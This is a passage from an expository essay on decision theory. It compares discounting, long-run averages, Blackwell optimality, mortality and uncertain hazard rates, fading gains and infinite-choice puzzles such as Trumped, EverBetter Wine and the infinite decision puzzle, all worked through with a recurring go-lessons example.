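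Chance creates this difficulty. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) studies two-player games without chance after small random changes to the payoffs. In these games, an algorithm that raises the discount factor toward 1 in steps finds the strategies with the best long-run average, and its expected running time is polynomial in the size of the game.

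### Lessons that run out and lessons that don't

Suppose the professional offers only N lessons. The player's situation is the number he has taken, from 0 to N, so the problem is finite and has a Blackwell-optimal plan. That plan is to take all N lessons at the start. By the purchase rule, he should do this if γ/(1 − γ) exceeds the last lesson's payback time in weeks.

| Lessons on offer | Weekly γ above which he takes them all | Equivalent yearly fall in weight |
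|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.9963 | 17% |
| 300 | 0.99963 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.9999997 | 0.0017% |

If the lessons never run out, there is no Blackwell-optimal plan. The discounting player's best number of lessons grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so any plan that is best at one discount factor stops being best at some higher one. The proof for finite problems fails because the player now has infinitely many plans. Stopping after n lessons and stopping after n + 1 are equally good at some γ, and this crossing point rises toward 1 as n grows, so there is no largest one.

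He also cannot adopt the limit of the best schedules as γ approaches 1. For any given week, a patient enough player should spend that week on a lesson, so the limit is to take lessons forever, which is the worst schedule of all. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes a simpler case of the same kind. An agent receives nothing until it acts, and then receives (k − 1)/k once, where k is the period in which it acts. An agent that lives for m periods should act in the last one. As m grows, the best period to act gets later without bound, so in the limit the agent never acts and gets nothing.

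Bias doesn't solve the problem either. The player reaches the highest flow rate, 504 utils a week, only with infinitely many lessons. Each lesson week falls 554 utils short of that rate, so every plan that reaches it has a bias of minus infinity, whether or not he wastes another 1,000 utils before he starts. Comparing two of these plans by the difference between their discounted values does count the waste, but it leads to the same endless swaps as the overtaking criterion.

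An infinite number of situations doesn't always rule out a Blackwell-optimal plan. *The Value of Temporary Control for the M/M/1 Queue* (2026) examines a queue that can grow to any length, where the agent chooses the length at which to switch to faster service. The best switching length never rises as the agent becomes more patient. Since it is a whole number and can't drop below zero, it eventually stops changing, and the resulting plan is Blackwell-optimal. The go player's best number of lessons, by contrast, rises without limit as he becomes more patient.

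### Plans for a cautious agent

All these results assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, consider an agent who values an uncertain total X at

(1/r) × ln(the expected value of e^(rX)),

where a negative r means that the agent dislikes risk. If X follows a bell curve, this equals its mean plus r/2 times its variance.

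Discounting makes such an agent less cautious about later gambles. Suppose r is −1 and a gamble has a mean of 1 util and a variance of 4. Today it is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent declines it. At a later date with a discount weight of ¼, the mean shrinks to ¼ and the variance to 4/16, so the gamble is worth ¼ − ⅛ = ⅛ and the agent plans to accept it. The best discounted plan may therefore depend on the date, even in a finite problem. Blackwell's proof no longer works because it needs a finite list of stationary plans.

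Pitera and Stettner report a weaker result for finite problems in which any situation can follow any other. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, an agent can achieve the best possible risk-adjusted long-run average by taking the rule that the best discounted plan prescribes for one particular period and following it in every period. How close the factor must be depends on which period the rule comes from. Even this weaker result can fail when there are infinitely many situations.

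### Adding the long run to a discounted sum

Graciela Chichilnisky proposed another combination in 1996, for choices that affect many generations. Instead of using one-off costs only to break ties, her criterion adds a discounted sum to a measure of long-run value, so that neither the near future nor the distant future decides every comparison. With the flow rate ρ as the long-run measure, the go player would maximize

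θ × (1 − γ) × V(γ) + (1 − θ) × ρ,

where θ is between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ converts the discounted sum into utils per week.

A one-off cost lowers the discounted part, and a permanent gain raises both parts, so the player now has a highest price. If he can buy a gain of g utils a week only today, he should pay c utils for it when

c < g × [γ/(1 − γ) + (1 − θ)/(θ(1 − γ))].

At a discount rate of 5% a year, a player with θ = ½ would give up at most about 2,027 utils to gain 1 util a week, twice as much as a player who only discounts would.

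A problem arises when he can postpone the purchase. He should take the first 209 lessons immediately, as a player who only discounts would. The 210th lesson lowers the discounted part by about 5 utils at the time he takes it, but adds 0.49 utils a week to his flow rate. If he waits 13½ years, he halves the discounted loss and keeps all of the long-run gain, and waiting another 13½ years halves the loss again. The same reasoning applies to every lesson after the 209th, so he always does better by postponing it further.

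No plan is best, because the player can improve any plan that includes later lessons by delaying them, but he loses their long-run benefit if he never takes them. If he reconsiders each week, he puts off the 210th lesson every time, so he plays forever at 454.7 utils a week, as a player who only discounts would. The weight he gives to the long run never affects what he does.

### Patience that grows with age

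Hutter connects averaging and discounting without letting γ approach 1. Suppose the agent gives each date t a fixed weight wₜ. The weights never increase from one date to the next, and their sum is finite. On date k, the agent values its future at

(wₖuₖ + wₖ₊₁uₖ₊₁ + …)/(wₖ + wₖ₊₁ + …),

a weighted average of all the payoffs still to come. Hutter proved that if payoffs stay within fixed limits, and if both this value and the ordinary running average approach a limit as time goes on, the two limits are equal. The choice of weights makes no difference.

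Either limit may exist without the other. With a constant discount factor, the future value of the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) alternates between 1/(1 + γ) before a good period and γ/(1 + γ) before a bad one, although the running average settles at ½. A stream that pays 1 util in periods 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31 and so on has a running average that never settles, but its future value approaches ½ if the weights shrink slowly enough, roughly as 1/(t × ln²t).

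Which of the two can fail depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a constant discount factor, half of the remaining weight always falls within the same number of periods, about 13 or 14 if γ is 0.95. Hutter favors weights such as

wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)),

for which the total weight from date t onward is 1/t, and half of it falls within the next t periods. An agent of age t therefore looks about t periods ahead, much as people of 30 may plan for the next 30 years. When this horizon grows in proportion to age, each limit exists exactly when the other does. Because the weights belong to calendar dates, the agent also keeps to its plans.

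Both limits ignore whatever happens in any finite stretch of time, so the theorem doesn't determine how much the player should give up for a lesson. The weights do determine this. In week t, the current week has weight 1/(t(t + 1)) and all later weeks together have weight 1/(t + 1), which is t times as much. The player should therefore give up at most t utils that week for 1 util in every later week, a maximum that is always finite and rises with his age.

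This also gives him a reason to wait. If he moves a lesson with cost c and weekly gain g from week t to week t + 1, the cost counts for less but he loses a week of the gain. The move is an improvement if

c(wₜ − wₜ₊₁) > g × wₜ₊₁,

which simplifies to t < 2c/g. He should take each lesson when his age reaches twice its payback time. The first lesson has a payback time of 37.4 weeks, so he takes it in week 75. The next two follow in weeks 78 and 81, and the gaps keep growing. He has had 96 lessons after ten years and almost 300 after a century.

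Under these weights, the player has a best plan even though the lessons never run out. He spends a shrinking share of his time with the professional, and his flow rate is 504 utils a week, the highest possible. Unlike a player who cares only about the flow rate, he also counts every util he wastes, so he has a reason to return to the board on schedule instead of putting it off.

The drawback is severe impatience at the start, because week 1 has as much weight as all later weeks together. The plan also depends on which week the player counts as the first, and the example gives no basis for choosing one. If he treated his first week in the coffee shop as week 1,000 of his life, he would begin with 160 lessons in a row instead of 74 weeks of play.

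## Mortality, uncertain futures and gains that fade

The commenter who invented the go player's problem also described two ways the player's future might be uncertain. In one, he has a 5% chance of dying each year. In the other, he lives forever, but strokes damage his skill and flashes of insight improve it. Either might give him a reason to stop taking lessons even if he values later utility as much as earlier utility.

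### A 5% chance of death each year

A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a stream ends, if it has not already ended. If the player's hazard rate is 5% a year, his chance of surviving t years is 0.95ᵗ. He earns nothing after he dies, so a util he would win in year t adds 0.95ᵗ utils to his expected total. An immortal player who discounts at 5% a year uses the same weights, so the two should make the same choices. The mortal player should take 209 lessons and then play for the rest of his life. This plan maximizes his expected total, even though he has a 19% chance of dying before he finishes studying.

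*Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) brought this method into economics. *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* (Bommier, 2007) explains that Yaari's model multiplies the utility of each age by the chance of reaching it and by a weight for pure time preference. The discount rate is then the mortality rate plus the rate of time preference. A player with a 5% hazard and a 1% time preference multiplies his weights by 0.95 × 0.99 each year, so he discounts at about 6%.

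A hazard rate is less arbitrary than a time preference, because the player can check it against evidence. Like a discount rate tied to calendar dates, it can vary without making him change his plans. If he has a 10% chance of dying this year and a 2% chance next year, a util in two years is worth 98% as much as a util in one year, both today and after he has survived the first year. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) proved that an agent with constant pure time preference who revises survival odds correctly always keeps to the original plan, however the hazard changes with age.

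### When choices change the risk

*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (Mintz-Woo, 2019) gives two conditions for treating a risk as a discount rate. The agent's choice must not affect how likely the event is, and whatever follows the event must be worth the same whichever option the agent chose. Lessons in go meet the first condition if they don't affect the player's health. They would fail the second if he founded a go school that outlived him, because his pupils would still benefit from what he had learned.

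Medical treatment fails the first condition. Suppose the player has had his 209 lessons and earns 454.7 utils a week. A treatment that lowers his yearly chance of death from 5% to 4% adds five years to his life expectancy and about 118,000 utils to his expected total, so he should accept it if he has to give up fewer utils than that. An immortal player who discounts at 5% would give up nothing for it.

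The same problem arises in climate policy. In *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, Tsur and Zemel add the hazard of an abrupt climate catastrophe to the discount rate. Because emissions affect this hazard, they find that greenhouse gas emissions should stop entirely at a finite date, so that the risk vanishes in the long run. They reach this result even though adding the hazard makes future benefits count for less, which might seem to favor doing less about emissions.

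Yaari's formula also assumes that the agent doesn't mind risk about the length of life. Bommier considers people who have no time preference but dislike that risk. Suppose someone will live for either one year or two, with equal chances, and each year brings 100 utils. By Yaari's formula, an extra util in the second year is worth half as much as one in the first. If the person instead maximizes the expected square root of lifetime utility, it is worth only 41% as much, because the first-year util also counts in the short life, where it raises the square root more. Such a person discounts at more than the hazard rate. Bommier shows that the two models can fit the same behavior as long as mortality stays the same. They make different predictions when mortality changes.

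### When the agent does not know the risk

A player may know that his hazard rate is constant without knowing what it is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out what this does to discounting, and Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, reproduce the main case. The agent's beliefs about the hazard rate λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so low rates are more likely than high ones. At a known rate, the chance of surviving to time t would be e^(−λt). Averaging over all the possible rates gives

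chance of surviving to t = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

With k equal to 0.05 a year, this falls much more slowly than the survival odds for a known hazard of 0.05.

| Years from now | Chance of being alive, known hazard | Chance of being alive, unknown hazard | Expected hazard if he is still alive | Median years left, unknown hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 20 |
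| 20 | 37% | 50% | 2.5% | 40 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 17% | 0.8% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2% | 0.1% | 1,020 |

Life expectancy is the sum of the chances of being alive at each moment. For the unknown hazard, the first thousand years contribute about 79 years to it and the first million about 216. The sum grows slowly but without limit, so the player's life expectancy is infinite. He is still certain to die someday, with an even chance of dying within 20 years. The median and every other percentile of his lifespan are finite, as a reader of the forum post *An Attempted Derivation of the Lindy Effect* pointed out about a similar case.

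The paradox returns if the player's life expectancy is infinite. The expected benefit of one more lesson then always outweighs its cost, so he keeps taking lessons until he dies and never plays a game.

His estimate of the hazard falls as he ages because survival is evidence against high rates. If his hazard were 20% a year, he would probably not have lasted 20 years. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, compares this to watching a radioactive atom of an unknown type. The longer the atom lasts, the longer we should expect it to keep lasting, even though it doesn't become more stable. This is a form of the *Lindy effect*, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer still.

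The survival odds have the same shape as the hyperbolic discount weights that led the homeowner in the earlier example to keep putting off cleaning the gutters. The player doesn't have that problem because he moves along the curve as he survives and learns, whereas the homeowner starts again at its steep beginning each day.

### How much depends on the lowest rates

Small changes in the player's beliefs can make his life expectancy finite. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider a broader family of beliefs, the gamma distributions, for which

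chance of surviving to t = 1/(1 + t/β)^α.

The number α determines how likely very low hazards are, and the expected hazard starts at α/β. If payoffs have an upper limit, the total is finite when α is above 1. If α is 1 or less and the payoff in every period is at least some fixed positive amount, the total is infinite. The exponential distribution has α equal to 1, the largest value that produces the paradox.

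Suppose α is 2 and β is 40 years. The expected hazard is still 5% at the start, but the player's life expectancy is now 40 years. The longer he survives, the more years he expects to have left, so more lessons become worthwhile. He should take about 220 at the start and then another about every six months at first, with the gaps growing. If he reaches 100 years of play, he will have had about 330. Hutter's weights, 1/(t(t + 1)), shrink similarly. The player's uncertainty gives him a reason to become more patient with age, and his beliefs about the hazard replace Hutter's arbitrary first week.

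Ord instead assumes the hazard is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum K. The chance of surviving to a distant date t is then about 1/(Kt), and life expectancy is again infinite. If the player is certain that his hazard exceeds some minimum, however low, his chance of surviving eventually falls exponentially and the sum is finite. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) recounts a corresponding result about discount rates, which Martin Weitzman showed in 1998. An agent who doesn't know which constant discount rate to use should discount the far future at the lowest rate that might be correct.

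For example, suppose the player's hazard is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1% a year. After he has survived for a century, the odds are about 150 to 1 that it is 0.1%. From then on he should plan much as if he were sure of that rate, which calls for 591 lessons. If the lower possibility were 0.01%, he would eventually want 820. Surviving a century gives him almost no evidence about which of those low rates is correct, so the number of lessons he plans depends on his guess about the lower rate.

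Any positive chance of living forever also makes his life expectancy infinite. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that he is immortal and, if he isn't, a 5% chance of dying each year. That 1% is enough to make every lesson worth taking. If he is still alive in a century, he should raise his estimate of the chance that he is immortal to 63%.

This is less of a problem for real people, who have evidence from millions of other lives. Life tables show that the human hazard rate rises roughly exponentially in later life, and one person's survival to 70 adds very little to that evidence. Ord also warns against relying on averages driven by durations far beyond anything observed. That warning seems right for the go player too, but it is advice about how far to trust an expectation, and he would need another rule to replace the expectation.

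### Extinction discounting

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, reject pure time preference between generations but allow a planner to weight each generation's utility by the probability that humanity survives long enough for that generation to exist. At an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, a life that begins in 500 years has 61% of the weight of a life that begins now. With a 2% annual time preference instead, it would have about one twenty-thousandth of the weight.

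Chichilnisky and colleagues derive these weights from a thought experiment by William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, in which an impartial planner imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in society. This doesn't work for an infinite population, because the probabilities would add up to 0 if each were zero and to infinity if each were the same positive number. They instead give everyone the same probability conditional on their generation existing. The total can then equal 1 if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite.

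That condition depends on population growth as well as the hazard. With a hazard of 0.1% a year and a stable population, the expected number is finite. If the population grew by 0.2% a year forever, each year's expected population would be 0.999 × 1.002 = 1.001 times the previous year's, and the sum would be infinite.

They also assume that extinction is certain eventually and that people can't change its probability. Their examples are asteroids, supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and the aging of the sun. If there is some chance that humanity never dies out, they suggest adding a measure of long-run utility to the discounted sum, weighted by that chance. The result has the same form as the criterion Chichilnisky proposed in 1996. For the go player, it would bring back the problem of lessons that are worth taking but always better to postpone.

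Derek Parfit objected that discounting for risk misstates our moral view, because distant harms are less likely but no less important. John Broome would rather list every possible outcome with its probability and value. Mintz-Woo replies that the discount rate doesn't measure how much future people matter, and that using it lets a planner avoid putting a value on extinction. The two methods give the same answer whenever Mintz-Woo's two conditions hold, so the choice between them is mostly practical. But listing the outcomes separately makes it easier to notice when a policy changes the risk.

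### Fixed planning horizons

A simpler approach is to count everything up to some date and ignore the rest. *The Infinity Fallacy*, a forum post, recommends this to people who accumulate resources but never use them. It suggests that they estimate how many years a gain will matter to them and ignore any growth after that. One commenter said that people in finance value an apartment by discounting its rent and stopping the calculation after 30 years, a limit the commenter thought arbitrary.

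A horizon treats the coffee shop as if it will close on a fixed date, and the number of lessons the go player should take depends on that date. He should take 127 lessons for a horizon of 10 years, 193 for 20 years and 233 for 30 years. If the horizon is his best estimate of when he will die or the coffee shop will close, it rests on the same kind of evidence as a hazard rate. If it isn't such an estimate, he has no more reason to choose 20 years than 30. With any horizon, he must also count a win on the last day in full but ignore a win the day after.

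If he always looks 20 years ahead, he won't keep to his plans. He plans to take 193 lessons, but after taking them he still has 20 years ahead of him, so he takes more and stops only after 211. If he keeps the original end date instead, he will eventually reach it and need another plan. Chichilnisky and colleagues make this point about societies, arguing that consistent planning has to allow for an indefinite future because a society will eventually reach any finite horizon.

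### Does limited foresight count as discounting?

The go player first appeared in a thread about this question, in reply to another participant who had claimed that agents with limited computing power discount the future because they can't examine all of it. A weak chess program searches only a few moves ahead and falls for sacrifices, as if it preferred short-term gains. With more computing power, it searches further and takes later consequences into account.

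The commenter replied that chess gives no reason to discount, since a win in 50 moves is as good as a win in 5. An agent that can't calculate everything should estimate the whole future roughly rather than calculate the first part exactly. Someone who judged a career by its first few years would never go to school, and a go player who looked only 30 weeks ahead would refuse even the first lesson, which takes about 37 weeks of play to break even.

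The other participant answered that ignoring later rewards is a kind of discounting, whatever the cause, and pointed out that chess programs do prefer quicker checkmates. The dispute was partly about the meaning of "discounting". The two did agree on how to distinguish caring less about the future from responding to risk. If an agent becomes safer and its discount rate doesn't fall, the discounting was at least partly a matter of preference. One can test for limited foresight similarly, by giving the agent more computing power. That wouldn't change the go player's behavior, since he can already calculate his expected earnings for any date. His difficulty is how to compare the totals.

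### Strokes and breakthroughs

In the commenter's other version, about every six months a small stroke turns 5% of the immortal player's wins into losses, and about once a year a breakthrough turns 10% of his losses into wins. The commenter asked whether this kind of uncertainty justifies discounting, guessed that it doesn't, and left the calculation to others.

Suppose the strokes and breakthroughs come at random at these average rates, and the player always plays fast. Let w be the share of games he can expect to win. Two strokes a year reduce it by 0.1w in total, and one breakthrough raises it by 0.1(1 − w), so

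dw/dt = 0.1(1 − w) − 0.1w = 0.1 − 0.2w.

This is zero when w is ½. Without lessons, he starts at 60% and drifts toward 50%, where he earns nothing on average.

To find the value of a lesson, imagine twins who have the same strokes and breakthroughs, but only one takes the lesson. He starts with a lead of 0.4 percentage points. Each stroke cuts the lead by 5%, because the better player has more wins to lose, and each breakthrough cuts it by 10%, because he has fewer losses left to turn into wins. On average, the lead shrinks at a rate of 20% a year, so the lesson's total value equals five years of gains at the initial rate (1/0.2 = 5). The first lesson initially adds 4.03 utils a week, so it is worth about 1,050 utils if he takes no others. That is well above its full cost of 150.8 utils, but he should now refuse the lesson if it costs more than about 1,050.

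One lesson eventually makes no difference to his flow rate, so he has to keep taking them. If he spends a share f of his weeks on lessons, spread evenly, they add 0.52f(1 − w) to the yearly change in w. His expected win rate settles at

w = (0.1 + 0.52f)/(0.2 + 0.52f),

and his average utility per week is

504 × (1 − f) × (2w − 1) − 50f.

| Share of weeks spent on lessons | Expected win rate | Average utils per week |
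|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 60% | 89 |
| 20% | 67% | 128 |
| 31% | 72% | 140 |
| 50% | 78% | 117 |
| 100% | 86% | −50 |

The best share is 31.1%, or about one lesson every three weeks, which gives an average of 139.7 utils a week. At that share, an extra lesson loses him about 275 utils in fees and missed games and brings in about 275 utils before its benefit disappears. The benefit fades faster than before because later lessons also leave fewer losses for it to prevent. Taking lessons more often would lower his average.

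This is the best timetable he can fix in advance. He could do better by watching his results and taking lessons whenever a stroke has set him back, though no plan can average more than about 165 utils a week.

The commenter guessed correctly that none of this requires the player to discount. A lesson's gains add up to a finite number, so he can compare them with its cost. The bias of a regular timetable is now finite too, so he can use it to break ties between plans with the same flow rate.

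The fading of the gains solves the problem, and the uncertainty is incidental. If the strokes and breakthroughs came on known dates, the gains would fade just as quickly. If instead his skill were permanent and the stakes at the coffee shop varied at random around their present level, the average gain from a lesson would never shrink despite the uncertainty, and he would again have a reason to take lessons forever. The gains must also fade fast enough. If they shrank only as slowly as the homeowner's hyperbolic weights, their total would still be infinite and would outweigh any finite cost.

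## Accepting every good offer and ending with nothing

The go player can reason himself into taking lessons forever, one week at a time, if his skill never fades. Philosophers have studied simpler puzzles of this kind, in which every offer looks good but accepting all of them is a disaster. One is "Trumped", from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004). Donald Trump has just arrived in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends tomorrow in Hell. After that, he would return to Purgatory forever. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts.

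The next evening, as his day in Hell ends, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and he accepts again. God repeats the offer every evening, and Donald always accepts. He spends eternity in Hell, while the number of days he is owed in Heaven keeps growing.

Let a day in Heaven be worth 1 util, a day in Hell −1 and a day in Purgatory 0. If Donald accepts n deals and then stops, he spends n days in Hell and 2n in Heaven, for a total of n utils. His total is finite wherever he stops, while the go player's was infinite, but he has the same trouble, so the trouble does not require an infinite total.

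### Trumped under each rule

Suppose Donald has already earned some days in Heaven. If he stops, he goes there tomorrow. If he accepts one more deal, he spends tomorrow in Hell instead, which puts him 2 utils behind. But his stay in Heaven then ends three days later, so he finishes 1 util ahead. By the overtaking criterion he should always accept one more deal, so no number of deals is best. Accepting forever is the worst plan, because no other plan has a lower running total on any date.

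If Donald eventually stops accepting deals, his flow rate is 0, because he spends all but finitely many days in Purgatory. If he accepts forever, it is −1. Maximizing the flow rate therefore rules out accepting forever, but leaves him indifferent between no deals, one deal and a million. A plan with n deals has a bias of n utils, so if he uses bias to break the ties, one more deal before stopping is always better and the original difficulty returns.

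Discounting gives him a stopping point. He loses the 2 utils tomorrow, but he gains the 3 extra days only after he has used up the 2n days in Heaven that he has already earned. With a daily discount factor γ, he should accept another deal if

γ²ⁿ × (1 + γ + γ²) > 2.

If his weights fall by 1% a day, the part in brackets is 2.97. The left side is 2.03 after 19 deals, so he should accept a twentieth deal. It falls to 1.99 after the twentieth, so he should then go to Heaven.

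| Deals accepted | Total (utils) | Flow rate (utils a day) | Value discounted at 1% a day (utils) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 8.9 |
| 48 | 48 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | −31.7 |
| Every deal | Minus infinity | −1 | −100 |

At a discount rate of 0.1% a day he should accept 203 deals, and at 0.01% a day he should accept 2,027. The number grows in proportion to his patience because each deal delays the next reward by only two more days. The number of lessons the go player took grew with the logarithm of patience.

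### Waiting for something better

Some similar puzzles have no repeated cost. In a 1983 passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever, and asked when we should drink it. The only drawback of waiting is the delay, but someone who always waits for the wine to improve never drinks it.

The flow rate is even less help here than in Trumped. One bottle adds nothing to a long-run average, so the flow rate is the same whether you drink it on some day or never. Discounting can give an answer if the wine improves slowly enough. If the wine is worth n utils on day n, someone who discounts at 1% a day should drink it on day 99 or day 100, which are equally good.

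In another example, a sealed box contains 1 util and doubles its contents every day until the owner opens it. Even with discounting at 1% a day, waiting is always better, because each extra day multiplies the discounted value by 1.98. The owner could toss a coin every day and open the box on heads. He has a ½ chance of 1 util, a ¼ chance of 2, a ⅛ chance of 4 and so on, so his undiscounted expected utility is ½ + ½ + ½ + …, which is infinite. By that measure the coin is better than any fixed date. But half the time it gives him a single util, and whenever it comes up heads he would prefer to wait another day.

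In the Devil's offer, which Edward Gracely published in 1988, each delay does harm the player. Ms. C is in Hell, and the Devil lets her play once for a place in Heaven. Her chance of winning is 1/2 if she plays today, 2/3 tomorrow, 3/4 the day after and so on. If she loses, she stays in Hell forever. Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game* (2012) gives her chance after a year as about 0.997268, and one more day would add only 0.000007. But that small increase is in her chance of endless joy, and waiting for it adds a single day of torment. Gracely asked why anyone should stay in a place forever to improve the chance of leaving it.

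With the same utilities as in Trumped, playing on day n gives her an expected flow rate of

n/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 1) = 1 − 2/(n + 1).

This gets closer to 1 the longer she waits, but it is −1 if she never plays. Judged by flow rate, waiting another day is therefore always better, whereas in Trumped it made no difference. If she discounts, she should choose the day that maximizes that day's weight times her chance of winning, γⁿ⁻¹ × n/(n + 1). With a discount of 1% a day, the ninth and tenth days tie for best, with a 90% and 91% chance of winning. With a discount of 5% a year, she should play on day 84.

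| Puzzle | Cost of each delay | Result of never stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Go lessons | 50 utils and a week's play | A loss of 50 utils every week |
| Trumped | A day in Hell | Hell forever |
| Devil's offer | A day in Hell | Hell forever |
| EverBetter Wine | Only the wait | No wine |
| Doubling box | Only the wait | An unopened box |

### A company that might fail

*An optimal stopping paradox*, a post on LessWrong, describes what looks like another case. A company grows at a steady rate and is worth βt after t years, but it may fail at any moment and leave its owner with nothing. Its chance of surviving for t years is e^(−αt). The post argues that the owner faces the same problem at every moment, because the growth and the risk ahead are always the same, so if he waits at the start, he will wait forever and get nothing.

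This argument overlooks the value that the company already has. Waiting always adds β a year, but a failure would cost the owner everything the company has gained so far. His expected loss from waiting is αβt a year, which starts at zero and keeps rising. He should wait only while

β > αβt,

or until t reaches 1/α.

Suppose the company's value grows by $1 million a year and its hazard rate is 10% a year. After five years it is worth $5 million, so waiting gains $1 million a year and loses, on average, $500,000 a year. After ten years the average loss equals the gain, and he should sell for $10 million.

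The post considers choosing a date in advance and sticking to it, but mistakenly regards the eventual sale as irrational. The date that looks best at the start, which maximizes βTe^(−αT), is also 1/α. The owner will be glad to sell when it arrives, so there is no paradox.

An owner would keep waiting and end with nothing if the gains from waiting always exceeded the expected losses. This would happen with a company that grew exponentially at 15% a year and had a hazard rate of 10%. It would also happen with a company whose value grew by a constant β a year, if the owner didn't know the hazard rate and the chance of surviving t years was 1/(1 + kt), as it was for the go player who didn't know his own hazard. After t years the company is worth βt and the expected hazard is k/(1 + kt), so the expected loss is β × kt/(1 + kt) a year. That is always less than the gain of β, so the owner never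 sells.

### When better and better plans approach a worse one

Suppose plan n is to accept n deals and then stop. On any given day, Donald is in Hell under every plan with a large enough n. Day by day, these plans therefore approach the plan of accepting forever. Their totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the total of the plan they approach is minus infinity. With V for the value of a plan,

limit of V(plan n) ≠ V(limit of plan n).

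Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this *discontinuity at infinity*. Each plan is better than the one before it, but that is no reason to choose the plan at the limit.

Discounting removes the discontinuity if payoffs stay within fixed limits. At a discount rate of 1% a day, everything that happens to Donald after day 1,000 adds or subtracts at most 0.0043 utils, so two plans that are identical until then differ in value by less than 0.009. As he accepts more deals, his discounted total eventually falls toward −100, which is also the value of accepting forever.

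Continuity also ensures that a best plan exists when an agent has finitely many options each day. Some sequence of plans has values that approach the upper limit of what any plan can achieve. Infinitely many of these plans must make the same choice on day 1, infinitely many of those must also agree on day 2, and so on. The plan made up of these shared choices reaches that limit.

Vann McGee constructed a similar case in 1999 using bets. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers these bets beforehand.

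| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if the coin never lands tails | $3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | $9 if it is on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if the first tails is on toss 2 | $21 if it is on toss 3 | $0.125 |

The bets continue this way without end. As an agent accepts more of them, their combined expected value approaches $2. But an agent who accepts them all is certain to lose $1, because every gain on one bet comes with a loss $1 larger on the next.

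McGee concluded that a rational agent's utility must have an upper limit. Yudkowsky, in *Trust in Bayes*, replied that the best choice in an infinite problem need not resemble the best choices in finite ones, because the payoff of the infinite plan isn't the limit of the finite payoffs. A reader defended McGee, arguing that a limit on utility guarantees that a series of favorable bets has a favorable total.

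Limiting an agent's utility doesn't stop it from waiting forever. Yudkowsky imagines an agent whose utility can't exceed the value of $1. Someone gives this agent 50 cents, then offers to exchange it for 75 cents tomorrow, then to exchange that for 87.5 cents the next day, and so on. The amounts approach a dollar, but an agent who accepts every exchange never gets to keep any money.

### Taking the larger profit every time

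An agent who always takes the larger profit can end up with less than one who always takes the smaller. *An Infinite Decision Puzzle* (Barrett and Arntzenius, 1999) showed this with a bank that has an endless stack of dollar bills numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle* (García Fronti, 2008) presents a simpler version. At every exchange, the agent can take the top bill, or he can take the top three and return the lowest-numbered bill he has. The exchanges happen at times 0, ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, so they are all over by time 1.

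The greedy agent takes three bills each time and makes $2 on every exchange. But he returns bill 1 at the first exchange, bill 2 at the second and bill k at the kth, so at time 1 he has nothing. An agent who takes one bill each time ends up with the entire stack.

Mark Machina objected that the rules cover only times before 1 and don't determine what the agent has at time 1. Pulier objected that the infinite sum of the agent's profits is not well defined. As García Fronti explains, Barrett and Arntzenius replied in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002) that the puzzle depends on where each bill goes and doesn't require adding up profits. Each bill follows a definite path that ends at the bank.

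This reply works if we can tell the bills apart. It also means that the profits alone don't determine the result. If the agent returned the highest-numbered bill in each group of three, he would still make $2 each time but would keep bills 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 and so on.

The puzzle also requires a moment after infinitely many exchanges. An agent who made one exchange a day forever would never reach such a moment, and the greedy agent would have twice as much money as the other agent on every date. Donald is in Hell every day, so he is badly off even without such a moment.

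### Satan's apple and the power to bind oneself

Arntzenius and colleagues think Donald makes a simple mistake by judging each deal without considering which later deals he will accept. They add that his best choice depends on whether God comes back after a refusal, which the story doesn't specify. If God renews the offer whenever Donald returns to Purgatory, Donald can take one deal at a time. He then spends one day in every three in Hell and the other two in Heaven, and averages a third of a util a day forever.

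If a refusal is final, he can't predict all his choices correctly and also make the best choice every evening. He should refuse a deal and go to Heaven if he expects to accept every later one, and accept it if he expects to stop at some later point. Suppose he would stop after ten deals. That is the best choice only if he would never stop after accepting an eleventh. But if he had accepted eleven and expected never to stop, he should stop immediately.

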